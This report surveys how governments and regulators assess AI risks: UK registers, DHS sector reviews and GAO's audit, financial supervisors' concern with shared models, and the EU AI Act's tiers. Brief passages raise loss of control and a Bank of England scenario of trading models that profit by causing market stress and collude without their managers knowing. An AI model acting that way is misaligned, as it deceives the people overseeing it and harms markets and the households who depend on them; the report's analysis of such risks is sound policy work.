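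Voice fraud arrived soon after *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* was published in 2018. In 2019, criminals reportedly used software to imitate a chief executive's voice and persuaded a British energy company to transfer about €220,000. The paper had also suggested that chatbots might "eventually" pass as another person in a video chat. In early 2024, about a year after the paper's five-year horizon ended, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid out roughly $25 million after a video meeting with faked colleagues. No attack like the one with the cleaning robot is publicly known, and the paper had noted that much of robotics was advancing more slowly than image recognition or games. On the whole, the paper did well on digital threats, where it had the most evidence.

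"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" explicitly left out accidents, indirect effects such as mass unemployment, and dangers that arise when parties without malicious intent compete, such as a "race to the bottom" on AI safety. It called such threats "real, important, and urgent" and cited earlier work on AI races by Stuart Armstrong and colleagues. Although this research was available, the report did not rate the risk of a race or say who should be responsible for it.

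Competition between developers intensified within the five-year period, after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The British government soon described a race to build the best models, although it is harder to show how much that race made the models less safe. A longer period would not have included the race, because the authors had excluded it on the basis of its cause. They had a better reason to exclude accidents and bias, which other researchers were already giving more attention than deliberate attacks.

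### Britain's separate periods

The UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*, published in October 2023, covered only about the next eighteen months. It explained that the technology was changing fast, experts disagreed on how to measure models, and the models could do too many things to assess completely. It drew partly on intelligence assessments and left out military uses.

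They expected generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content) to amplify existing risks more than create new ones, with cybercrime, fraud and child sexual abuse images the most pressing. They gave each probability term a numerical range, so "highly unlikely" meant a 10 to 20% chance and "unlikely" meant 25 to 35%. They judged it highly unlikely that open-source models would be more capable than the leading commercial ones by 2025. This forecast held up, as Chinese developers such as DeepSeek narrowed the gap that year but did not overtake the leading commercial models.

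They also thought that generative AI was unlikely to "fully automate" computer hacking by 2025. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its Claude model for 80 to 90% of the work in a spying campaign against about thirty organisations. People still made a few of the important decisions, so the forecast was literally correct. But a security team that had waited because of it would have been badly prepared. "By 2025" could also mean either the beginning or the end of the year.

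The government also examined the longer term. According to the UK government's *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*, a companion paper released at the same time covered harm to society and loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or correct an AI system. Another companion, *Future risks of frontier AI*, presented five scenarios for 2030. Together, the companion papers covered most of what the short paper omitted, except the military risks it excluded, but someone who read only the short paper would have seen a much narrower set of dangers.

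The National Risk Register, which the government publishes for emergency planners, businesses and voluntary groups, makes a similar division. The minister Dan Jarvis told Parliament that the register concentrates on "acute" risks, meaning distinct events that need an emergency response and are likely to occur in the next two to five years (Parallel Parliament, *Climate Change*, 2025). An acute risk can be given a probability over a set period. For example, the 2023 edition listed a 5 to 25% chance of a serious cyberattack on critical infrastructure over two years (Telecoms Tech News, 2023).

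The UK government treats AI itself as a "chronic" risk, a longer-term problem that can make emergencies more likely or more severe. In July 2025 it published the *Chronic risks analysis*, its first dedicated assessment of medium-term and long-term risks. The analysis covers 26 of these risks, including the use and capability of AI, and so gives AI more space than a passing mention in a list of emergencies would.

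But a long-lasting risk can also do damage suddenly. Loss of control could build up over years and then cause an event that needs an emergency response within hours. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that when an MP asked whether the next national register would include such scenarios, Jarvis did not say that it would, but replied that the science and technology department keeps a separate AI risk register that includes them. Loss of control therefore has a responsible owner in the government and is visible there, though it may not be visible to a local emergency planner who works from the national register.

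The 2026 register came out that July. Defence Online (2026) reported seven new risks, including interference in democracy, "digital resilience failure", and cyberattacks on data infrastructure, water infrastructure and police systems. It described AI as making cyberattacks more sophisticated and more common. Like the Forum's two-year ranking, the register lists AI's short-term effects under the damage they cause.

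The entry on digital resilience draws on the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, when a faulty update to security software disabled computers around the world. The register had no such category until two years later. The time horizon does not explain this, because an assessment of acute risks should cover a sudden event that needs an immediate response. The assessors considered the right period but had no scenario for such an outage.

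### A thirty-year question in the United States

American lawmakers chose a much longer horizon in the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, which asked the Department of Homeland Security to assess the risk of global catastrophe and human extinction over the next 30 years. The resulting *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, carried out by the research organisation RAND and published in 2024, examined asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, severe pandemics, rapid climate change, nuclear war and AI. It concluded that the overall risk had been growing and would probably continue to grow in the coming decade. It considered AI both as a danger in itself and as something that could make other catastrophes, such as pandemics and nuclear war, more likely.

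The thirty-year horizon allowed RAND to consider AI alongside dangers that an eighteen-month study would have no reason to mention. But the law set a high minimum severity as well as a long horizon, so the assessment excluded fraud and discrimination unless they contributed to a catastrophe. The quality of the evidence also varies greatly between risks. Geologists can estimate how often supervolcanoes erupt from traces of past eruptions, but there is no record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate a rate. Only two of the thirty years have passed, so it is far too early to judge the assessment by what has happened.

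### Why assessors keep to short periods

The best reason for a short horizon is that small errors grow with time. Suppose the chance of risk A rises by half each year instead of doubling. After two years its total is 0.25% instead of 0.3%, a difference too small for any monitoring to detect. After ten years its total is about 11% instead of 72%, and B, at 18%, ranks first again. Both growth rates give the same two-year ranking, but an assessor who looks ten years ahead has to choose between them with almost no evidence.

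Short forecasts also make people accountable. In its 2025 report, the World Economic Forum acknowledged that two years earlier its respondents had overlooked armed conflict as a leading two-year risk. The short period exposed the mistake while the people responsible were probably still in their jobs. Accountability also requires clear wording, as the British forecast about hacking shows. No single outcome can refute a forecast of 25 to 35%, so it takes many such forecasts to tell whether an assessor's judgement is good.

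Short-term findings are also easier to use. In May 2025 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published an assessment of AI and cyberattacks over the next two years, warning that AI would almost certainly shorten the time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first attacks on it. A company can respond at once by installing updates faster, but it would struggle to respond so specifically to a warning about 2036.

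Rankings over longer periods can still give early warning. According to the World Economic Forum's *Global risks in 2026 and over the past 5 years* (2026), geoeconomic confrontation was 9th on the ten-year list in both 2022 and 2023, and first on the two-year list in 2026. Governments that took the earlier rankings seriously had a few years to prepare. However, in the 2024 edition respondents rated it as less severe over both two and ten years, so the warning was inconsistent, and respondents may have been reacting to the news as much as anticipating it.

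The time horizon an assessment needs depends largely on how long a response takes. In the original example, the yearly chance of A overtakes that of B in the sixth year. If a defence against A takes five years to build, work has to begin in the first year, when a two-year assessment puts A at 0.3% and B at 4%. Training inspectors or negotiating a treaty can take that long, so officials need at least a rough idea of the risks after the fifth year.

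## Sector reviews of critical infrastructure and finance

In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which told federal agencies to assess the risks of using AI in the country's critical infrastructure. The term covers systems such as water, electricity and payments, whose loss would badly damage the nation's security, economy or public health. Federal policy divides these systems into 16 sectors, each overseen by at least one of nine agencies. The order required these agencies to report to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) within 90 days and every year after that. In the first round they submitted 17 reviews, one for each sector and a separate one for elections, which officially belong to the government facilities sector.

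Most of the agencies followed a template from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), a part of DHS. It sorted risks into three categories:

- **Attacks using AI.** A criminal might use a chatbot to write messages that trick a power company's staff into revealing their passwords.
- **Attacks targeting AI systems.** An intruder might tamper with the data that a water company's software relies on, so that it adds the wrong dose of a chemical.
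- **Failures in AI design and implementation.** Without any attacker, a program that learned from mild winters might underestimate the demand for gas in a cold one.

Each category begins with an attack or a malfunction, so harm from AI that works as its designers intended is hard to place in any of them. Such harm can occur, for example, when many companies' software reacts to the same news in the same way.

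### What the auditors found

In December 2024 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, published *DHS Needs to Improve Risk Assessment Guidance for Critical Infrastructure Sectors*. GAO checked whether each sector review had carried out six tasks from federal guidance on risk. Its counts are as follows.

| Task | Fully done | Partly done | Not done |
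|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the method | 15 | 2 | 0 |
| Identify uses of AI | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| Identify risks | 0 | 16 | 1 |
| Measure the level of risk | 0 | 0 | 17 |
| Identify remedies | 16 | 0 | 1 |
| Match remedies to risks | 0 | 7 | 10 |

To identify a risk fully, an agency had to describe the threat, the weakness it could exploit, the likelihood and the impact. Most reviews covered everything except the likelihood, which only one included. None combined likelihood and impact into a level of risk. The harms named in the reviews were still visible because each sector had an agency responsible for it, but an official who could fund only one remedy could not tell from the reviews which risk to address first. One review also mentioned several strategies for keeping a network reliable without saying what they were.

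GAO did not say which agency or sector each finding concerned, because the reviews may contain sensitive information. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the one agency that gave a likelihood was responsible for nuclear reactors or shopping centres.

### The deadline, the template and the boundary

The template probably explains more of the shortcomings than the ninety-day deadline, though the agencies told the auditors that the deadline was too short, and this is easy to believe. The template had sections for the method, the uses of AI, the risks and the remedies, but none for likelihood, the level of risk, or how the remedies matched the risks. The agencies did badly on all three of these missing items and well on nearly everything the template covered. If time had been the main problem, the weaknesses would probably have been in different places.

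DHS could fix the short deadline and the incomplete form without changing what the agencies examined. It began in August 2024 with a new template that called for percentages or rankings, linked remedies to particular uses, and included risks that cross sectors. GAO found that the new template still did not fully cover likelihood.

Starting from known uses limits a review in a different way. CISA officials told GAO that they had focused on identifying uses of AI and then the risks of those uses. The approach was reasonable because the technology was changing quickly and the sectors had few records of past failures, but it misses risks from uses nobody has listed yet. More time would have made the list longer, but it would still have covered only what companies were already doing or planning.

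The agencies found more than 150 beneficial uses, most often involving predictive AI, such as software that estimates when a machine will break down. They considered more complex uses a matter for the future, according to Industrial Cyber's *US DHS delivers safety and security guidelines to secure critical infrastructure*. DHS remarked that generative AI might soon change this. A capability-based assessment would have started with what a general-purpose model could do in a control room, whether or not any control room used one.

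This limit applies only partly to the category of attacks using AI, because an attacker can use a model that the targeted sector has never adopted. Even in this category, the agencies mostly expected AI to improve the methods that attackers were already using.

### Ten sectors and one shared model

Sector reviews can miss a common-mode failure even if every agency does its work perfectly. In an invented example, ten sectors each report a 1% chance of serious failure in any year. If the failures are independent, the chance that five or more sectors fail in the same year is about 2.4 in 100 million. There are 252 ways to choose five sectors out of ten, and the probability that only those five fail is 0.01⁵ × 0.99⁵. The chance of six or more failures adds very little to the total.

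Now suppose that half of each sector's 1% annual risk of failure comes from one AI model that all ten sectors use, and the other half comes from the sector's own separate problems. The model fails badly in 0.5% of years, and every sector fails with it. The chance that a given sector fails in a year is then 1 − 0.995 × 0.995, or 0.9975%, so every agency can still truthfully report about 1%. But all ten sectors now fail together about once in 200 years.

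| | All causes separate | Half the risk from one shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance that a given sector fails | 1% | about 1% |
| Average number of sector failures a year | 0.1 | about 0.1 |
| Chance of at least one failure in a year | 9.6% | 5.4% |
| Chance of five or more failures in a year | 0.0000024% | 0.5% |

An official who added up the ten reports would get the same total in both cases. The official might even find the second case more reassuring, because when failures happen together, more years have none. The shared model has about a 90% chance of causing no disaster in twenty years, so twenty years without one would be little evidence of whether the sectors share a weakness.

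The example does not depend on one model bringing down all ten sectors, which may seem unrealistic. If the model fails in 1% of years and each sector has an even chance of coping without it, every agency still reports an annual risk of about 1%, and five or more sectors fail together roughly once in 160 years. The more important assumption is that half the risk comes from a shared source, and nobody knows the true share for American infrastructure.

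GAO's recommendation would have led the agencies to fill in the 1%. To tell the two cases apart, someone also has to ask every sector which models and suppliers it depends on and how long it could manage without them.

### Comparing the sectors

The order also required the agencies to work with CISA to consider risks that cross sectors, and CISA held a workshop on the subject in November 2023. CISA later compared the agencies' reviews, and DHS used the results in the safety guidelines for infrastructure operators that it published in April 2024.

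Industrial Cyber reports that CISA sorted the uses of AI into ten categories, including forecasting, physical security and customer service, and found that the sectors had mainly adopted AI for work that was already partly automated. The agencies' remedies included managing risks from technology suppliers, checking data and models, and having people monitor automated processes.

A comparison of this kind shows similarities in how sectors use AI, but not necessarily whether they depend on the same models. Two sectors that both use AI for forecasting may rely on different models, while a bank's customer service and a hospital's record-keeping may run on the same one. Supplier risk management comes closer to identifying these shared dependencies, but each company usually reviews only its own suppliers, so it may know that it depends on a certain model without knowing who else does.

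Clinton, who heads the Internet Security Alliance, an industry group, drew on five sector reviews by organisations with no common regulator or threat model. All five found that companies were adopting AI faster than they could govern it. Since the reviewers worked separately, their agreement is fairly good evidence that the problem is widespread, but not of a common-mode failure, where many companies fail from the same cause, because each company could be careless with a different product.

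Sectors also struggle to warn each other about problems with AI. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that organisations have established channels for sharing information about cybersecurity but no equivalent for AI. A hospital that discovers a dangerous flaw in a model may have no obvious way to alert a water company using the same model. CSET proposes that the agencies use the existing cybersecurity channels for AI security, but it is less clear where companies should report accidents.

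### What became of the annual reviews

The agencies were due to finish their second round of reviews by the end of January 2025. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, which removed the requirement. In March, Executive Order 14239 began a review of federal policy on infrastructure and emergency preparedness. DHS paused its work under a 2024 memorandum that had confirmed the sixteen sectors and made CISA the national coordinator for their security.

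DHS has told GAO that the agencies cannot develop any sector-specific risk assessments until that review is complete. DHS had promised the missing guidance by March 31, 2025, but in July 2026 GAO still listed its recommendation as open, with an estimated completion date of March 31, 2027. GAO's update does not mention a second round of AI reviews. The pause comes from a general reconsideration of infrastructure policy, so it does not show that officials judged the AI reviews worthless. The only round that GAO has audited describes the sectors as they were in the winter of 2023–2024, when few of them had much experience with generative AI.

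In April 2026, NIST (2026) issued a concept note for a guide to managing AI in critical infrastructure. The guide would give the sectors common definitions and help them cooperate, which could make future reviews easier to compare. But it is meant to help operators manage risks and does not assess how large those risks are.

### Why financial supervisors study shared models

Financial supervisors know from long experience that institutions can fail together. Before the 2008 crisis, many banks misjudged the same risks at the same time, a pattern that checking each bank separately can miss. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, applied this lesson to AI as early as 2017. *The Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (FSB, 2024) repeats the earlier warning that a shock could affect a group of firms with the same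 models and data "as if it were a single institution". This is the second case in the invented example, with banks in place of sectors.

The FSB gives several reasons why firms might use the same models. They may copy each other, or find that only a few products are good enough. A model may improve as more firms use it, which attracts still more of them. Firms may also share a source of data without knowing it, because developers often do not disclose what they trained a model on. Most banks cannot afford to train a large language model themselves, so they start from one that a technology company has built. Most such models have a similar design and were trained partly on the same web pages. A bank can add its own data, but the core of the model stays the same.

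Trading programs can cause trouble without malfunctioning. If many of them process bad news in the same way, they may all sell at once and push prices down further than the news justified. Each firm might then sensibly switch off its automated system to limit its losses, but the FSB warns that many firms doing so together could deepen the crisis. An agency using CISA's three categories would have struggled to classify this risk, since there is no attacker and all the systems work as their owners intend.

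Shared models do not always make markets move together. The FSB notes that AI could also help investment firms offer more individualized strategies, which would make their trades less alike. If banks mainly use language models to draft documents and find information, the effect on markets will probably be minimal.

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) separates weaknesses in a single firm from weaknesses in the system as a whole. Every bank may control its own risks well and still contribute to a crisis, because no bank has much reason to consider what happens if the others act as it does. In one of the Bank's scenarios, many lenders build on the same open-source component, which has an unnoticed error. They all underestimate the same risk and lend too cheaply. When the losses arrive, they cut back on lending, which hurts households and businesses. In another scenario,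 a widely used model from an outside supplier stops working and many firms cannot make urgent payments. The Bank cites the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 as a sign that such disruption is possible. AI did not cause that outage, but one company's mistake spread to many others through a shared product.

The Bank also considers trading models that act with little supervision. Such a model might learn that it makes more money when markets are under stress, and then help cause that stress. It might also collude with other models without its human manager knowing. The Bank wants to monitor these possibilities, but it did not report that any firm's model had behaved this way.

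### How much the supervisors can measure

The supervisors understand how a shared failure could happen far better than they know how likely it is. The Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) draws on 28 responses to a survey of the board's members. A large majority of respondents collected data on how financial firms use AI, but only a few collected data on whether AI was making markets move together. Respondents used different definitions of AI, most of their reporting schemes were voluntary for firms, and many of their surveys were irregular. Firms cannot always supply the information either. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, around half of the firms that responded said they only partly understood the AI they used.

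Finance has a gap similar to the one GAO found in the infrastructure reviews. However, financial supervisors have named the shared failure and taken responsibility for it, so the harm is visible even though its probability is still unknown.

Responsibility has not yet led to much direct control over the suppliers. Since November 2024 Britain has had rules for "critical third parties", outside companies whose failure could threaten the financial system. The finance ministry decides which companies the rules apply to, but had not yet designated any, as Breeden (2026), a deputy governor of the Bank, acknowledged in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*. She was answering a parliamentary committee that had accused the Bank of a "wait and see" approach and wanted the major AI and cloud providers designated by the end of 2026. She rejected the accusation, saying that financial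 firms were not yet using advanced AI in a way that endangered the system, but that the risk could grow rapidly. The Bank was also working with foreign counterparts on simulations of when AI trading agents start to behave like a herd. Simulation is a sensible way to study an event with no historical record, though the results depend on how closely the simulated agents resemble real ones.

### Borrowing to build AI

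The Bank's April 2025 assessment focused on four subjects: AI in banks' and insurers' main decisions, AI in trading, reliance on AI suppliers, and cyberattacks. All four concern the use of AI. The Bank said the list was not complete, and mentioned that AI might ruin some companies that owe money to banks. The four subjects did not include the borrowing that pays for AI's data centres, although a bank that does not use AI itself can still lose money by lending to the companies that build them.

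The Bank soon considered a wider range of risks. Breeden recounts that in October 2025 its Financial Policy Committee first warned of a sharp fall in the prices of AI-related shares and other assets, and that it published an analysis in December. Until then, technology companies had paid for most of the construction from their own profits and shareholders' money, but their debts were rising quickly.

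The subject had become one of the Bank of England's main concerns by November, when it published its *Financial Stability Report* (2026). Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports the Bank's estimate that the largest cloud companies would issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as the year before and about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. The Bank put these companies' total potential exposure, including debt, leases, guarantees and promises to buy equipment, at just over $4 trillion, according to *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* (Faisal, 2026). Much of this exposure would cause no harm if AI earns what investors expect, and the total is not a forecast of losses.

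The crash that the Bank worries about has not happened, and the Bank began correcting its April 2025 omission about six months later. Its remit to protect the whole financial system from any threat probably made this easier. An agency told to assess how its sector uses AI would have had less reason to look at who was lending to AI companies. The FSB deliberately left AI's broader economic effects out of its 2025 work on monitoring, on the grounds that their consequences for financial stability were unclear. In September 2026, Andrew Bailey, chair of the FSB and governor of the Bank of England, warned that concentrated and intertwined investment in AI could end in a market correction, according to TechRadar's *Bank of England head warns AI threatens financial stability*.

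A single company can also pose risks both as a supplier and as a borrower. The Bank's $4 trillion covers Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, which all sell cloud services and borrow to build data centres. If one of them got into serious financial trouble, a bank could lose money on that company's bonds and also risk disruption to the computers that run the bank's payments. Supervisors who study suppliers and borrowers separately could underestimate this risk in the same way as the ten agencies in the invented example.

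### Beyond the financial system

These assessments do not focus on financial harm that is too small to threaten the financial system. If several lenders use a model that wrongly rejects applicants from one neighbourhood, they may be unable to buy a home, but the system will remain stable. The Bank mentions biased decisions and some households losing services, and treats them partly as a source of legal claims against lenders. Its focus on the whole system works somewhat like a severity floor. Other regulators are responsible for protecting individual customers.

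Supervisors also know less about firms they do not regulate, including some of the investment funds most likely to use AI for trading. Their methods are of limited use for harms that arise when AI agents from many companies interact across the economy, or when people slowly lose influence over decisions, because there is no single supplier or sector to examine.

A review confined to finance reveals only part of the shared dependence on AI suppliers. The Bank of England can ask British banks which AI suppliers they use and how quickly they could switch, but it has no power to ask hospitals or electricity companies the same questions. If a major supplier failed, those organisations would compete with the banks for the same spare computers and engineers.

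## How the EU AI Act moved from listing uses to regulating models

The AI Act, the European Union's main AI law, covers banks, hospitals and electricity companies together, so it avoids some of the gaps between sector reviews. Its boundary has changed since the first draft, which regulated AI almost entirely according to what people use it for. The final law also regulates the most capable models according to what they can do. *AI Act*, a guide from the European Parliament's research service, describes the result as regulating AI systems according to their risks and general-purpose models according to their capabilities. A model is the trained program, and a system is a product that contains one, as ChatGPT contains a GPT model. The company that develops and sells either is its "provider".

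### The proposal of April 2021

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, assumed that an AI system's risk follows from its "intended purpose", meaning the use the provider describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. Two companies selling nearly identical image recognition software could therefore have had very different duties. A company whose software sorted holiday photographs would have had none, while one whose software identified travellers at a border would have needed a full assessment.

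A provider worked down through four tiers. It first checked a short list of prohibited practices, such as social scoring by public authorities. It then checked whether its system was high-risk. A system was high-risk if it was a safety component of a product, such as a lift, that already needed an outside safety check, or if its purpose appeared in Annex III, a list of uses in eight areas: biometric identification, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and justice. Providers of high-risk systems had to manage risks, use suitable data, keep records and make human oversight possible.

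The third tier included chatbots and deepfakes, for which the main duty was to tell people that AI was involved. Everything else counted as minimal risk and brought no new obligations.

This design kept the burden on the uses most likely to hurt someone, and it let legislators argue in public about which uses those were. But the Commission could add a use to Annex III without a new law only if the use fell within one of the annex's eight areas. Legislators would have to amend the Act to cover a danger in any other area.

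### Why a general-purpose model did not fit

OpenAI had been offering GPT-3 to developers for almost a year when the Commission published its draft. The company could truthfully have said that the model's purpose was to generate text, which was not listed in Annex III, so OpenAI would have had few duties or none. If a recruitment firm then used the model to rank job applicants, the firm would have become the provider of a high-risk system. It would have had to give the authorities evidence about training data it had never seen and a model it could not change.

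If a model's purpose instead includes every foreseeable use, GPT-3 would have been high-risk in all eight areas. The draft required training data suited to the particular geographical, behavioural or functional setting in which people would use the system. A provider can check this for software that marks French school exams, but not for a model meant for every setting. Depending on how "purpose" is read, the draft therefore required either almost nothing of a general-purpose model or something impossible.

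Deliberate misuse was another gap. Providers had to consider foreseeable misuse only if a system's intended purpose had already made it high-risk. Because the scheme started from the provider's intentions, it did not account for someone asking a chatbot for help with a weapon.

Two groups saw this problem within four months of the proposal, and both started from the model rather than its uses. In August 2021 the Future of Life Institute urged the EU to bring general-purpose systems into the law. That same month, researchers at Stanford published a report on what they called "foundation models", warning that everything built on such a model inherits its flaws.

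### The repairs of 2021 to 2023

The Council, which represents the governments of the member states, first wrote the gap into a draft of the law. Its November 2021 text stated that selling a general-purpose system would not alone bring it under the law. Whoever gave the system a regulated purpose would become its provider.

The Council reversed course in its final position of 6 December 2022. It applied some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems that people might use for high-risk purposes, and left the Commission to decide later how to adapt them. A provider could avoid these requirements by excluding all high-risk uses in its instructions, as long as it did so in good faith. The Council was still regulating models by their possible uses, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

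In June 2023, Parliament instead proposed separate duties for providers of foundation models, which it defined by their broad training data and adaptability to many tasks. These providers would have to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy, whatever the model's eventual use. Parliament set no minimum size, so a university providing a small language model would have had much the same duties as OpenAI had for GPT-4.

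France, Germany and Italy objected that November. They argued that the risk lies in how AI is applied, not in the technology itself, and wanted developers to follow codes of conduct, with no penalties at first. In December, the negotiators reached a compromise that kept binding rules but reserved the strictest ones for a few models.

### The threshold of 10²⁵ operations

The final Act entered into force in August 2024. It requires every provider of a general-purpose model to document the model, give information to companies that build on it, and publish a summary of the training data, with some exceptions for open-source models. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models from theft.

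The Act presumes that a model belongs to this second group if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are single calculations such as multiplying two numbers. Training a typical language model takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token (a word or part of one) in the training text. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is under the threshold. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on the same text would exceed it, at about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations.

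A developer can calculate this number before training starts, when nobody can yet test the model. But the amount of computation used in training is an imperfect measure of capability. A small model that learns from a larger one's answers can become more capable than its own training total suggests, and so can a model that gets more computing time to work on each question. The Act therefore only presumes that a model above the threshold has the relevant capabilities. Its provider can argue that it lacks them, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold, partly on the basis of how many people and businesses use it.

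The Act defines systemic risk more narrowly than everyday usage does. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The standard therefore rises as the technology advances. Read literally, the definition could exempt a model once its capabilities fall behind the most advanced ones, even if they are as dangerous as before.

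### What the Code of Practice makes providers assess

The Act leaves the details of how to assess a systemic risk to the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which is voluntary. Thirteen independent experts wrote the code with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to the Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). Meta announced that it would not sign the code. Providers that do not sign must show in some other way that they comply with the Act.

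The safety chapter of the Code requires signatories to assess four risks for every model with systemic risk:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm, including making it much easier for someone to acquire or use such weapons.
- Loss of control over a model.
- Large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, for example on critical infrastructure.
- Harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers.

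For each risk, the provider writes scenarios of how it could cause harm, gathers outside evidence, tests the model, and estimates probability and severity. It then compares the result with criteria for acceptable risk, which it sets and justifies itself. If the risk is unacceptable, the provider adds safeguards and repeats the process. It must complete a full assessment before putting the model on the market, and it must report on the assessment to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

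Providers must also look for other systemic risks. The Code lists many examples to consider, including major accidents, discrimination, public mental health, environmental damage, economic security and concentration of power. But a provider can consider one of these, conclude that it is not systemic, and stop assessing it. The four specified risks are always visible because the provider has to produce evidence and a level of risk for each, while the others become visible only if the provider decides they are systemic.

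The earlier invented example, in which the failure of one shared model brings down ten sectors, shows how much depends on that decision. The Code mentions critical sectors in its examples and lists the number of business users and poor reliability as possible sources of risk. A careful provider would therefore investigate this risk, but another could argue that an outage is not "specific to" advanced capabilities, since a simple program can also fail and disrupt its users, as the CrowdStrike update did.

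Under the Code, providers should consider the software around the model and the computing power available to it, where they can reasonably foresee these. They should also monitor the model after release. The assessment therefore includes some of the context of use, but only what the provider can foresee or observe.

### What remains outside the Act

The Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, because the EU treaties leave national security to the member states. Its recitals add that international law is a more suitable framework for weapons. The exclusion depends on how a system is used. A company that sells one general-purpose model to hospitals and to an army still has a provider's duties for that model, but the Act does not require anyone to assess what happens when the army uses it to select targets. If the army's system is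 later used for a civilian purpose, even temporarily, the Act applies to that use.

The law also leaves out people who use AI privately, models and systems developed solely for scientific research, and most testing before release. A model trained only on biological data may not count as general-purpose. Cars, aircraft, trains and ships are subject mainly to their own safety laws, and the EU is supposed to add similar AI requirements to those laws over time.

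The Act formally covers minimal-risk systems but does not require anyone to assess most of them. How many harms go unnoticed in this tier depends on whether companies can classify their systems correctly.

### Sorting real systems into the tiers

In March 2023 appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes the use of AI in business, published an early test of the tiers. Its *AI Act* (2023) covers 106 systems from ten business functions, such as marketing, purchasing and human resources. Working from public descriptions and the drafts then under negotiation, it classified 19 systems (18%) as high-risk and 44 (42%) as low-risk, and found one that the law might prohibit. It could not classify the remaining 42 (40%).

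The share of high-risk systems could therefore be from 18 to 58%, whereas the Commission had expected 5 to 15%. Nine of the ten systems in human resources were high-risk and 13 of the 14 in marketing and sales were low-risk, but 7 of the 10 in accounting and finance were unclear.

Most of the doubts were about where one of the law's categories ends. One was whether software that recommends which employee should do a job has allocated the task. Another was whether a bank that searches for money laundering because the law requires it to is acting on behalf of the police. A program that predicts when a machine will need repair may affect safety without being part of the machine. More technical information would not settle the first two doubts, because they depend on what the legislators meant.

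The 40% figure is not a good estimate for the law in force. appliedAI reported that, based on discussions with the European institutions, most of the unclear cases could fall into the lower tier. The final Act also added a filter that lets a provider declare that a system in an Annex III area poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The appliedAI Institute's *Risk Classification Database* notes that the 2023 exercise came before this filter, drew mainly on industrial systems, and sometimes lacked details about them. The filter may have shifted some of the doubt to what counts as a narrow task.

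A larger study, the appliedAI Institute's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, followed in 2026, under the final Act. It examined 2,451 uses of AI at 628 German start-ups. A language model made the first classification, and legal experts reviewed it. The researchers could not classify 69 of the start-ups (11%). Of the other 559, they put 25.4% in the high-risk tier, 26.3% in the transparency tier and 48.3% in the low-risk tier.

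The Commission's 5 to 15% is an estimated share of applications, while the institute classified each German AI start-up by its riskiest use. The two figures are therefore not directly comparable, although the institute concludes that the Commission's estimate does not hold for these start-ups. The start-ups had about four uses each. If 7% of all uses were high-risk and were spread at random, a company with four uses would have a 25% chance (1 − 0.93⁴) of having at least one high-risk use. A quarter of companies could therefore be high-risk even if the Commission's estimate was right. The true share of high-risk uses is probably above 7%, because one company's products tend to resemble each other, but the published percentages do not show by how much.

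Among 111 start-ups working with generative AI, 59% had transparency duties and only 12% had duties for high-risk systems. The rules based on use therefore require little more than a label for most of these products. Any serious danger in the underlying models has to be identified under the separate rules for models.

The Commission was supposed to publish guidelines on the high-risk tier by February 2026. It published a draft in May and invited comments until 23 June, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026). The draft includes examples from various sectors, the kind of help appliedAI had asked for three years earlier.

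### What the digital omnibus changed

By then the high-risk rules were due to apply in less than three months, and companies still lacked the technical standards meant to explain how to comply. The Commission had asked Europe's standards bodies for them in 2023. According to the European Parliament guide, the bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published the first standard, on quality management, only in October 2026.

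In November 2025, the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed delaying the rules. They would start six or twelve months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other guidance were available, with final deadlines in case they never were, according to CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI*. Parliament preferred fixed dates and adopted that position by 569 votes to 45, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The final law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), set fixed dates. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline for Annex III.

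| Rules | Original date | Date after the omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| First eight prohibited practices | 2 February 2025 | unchanged |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | unchanged |
| High-risk uses in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

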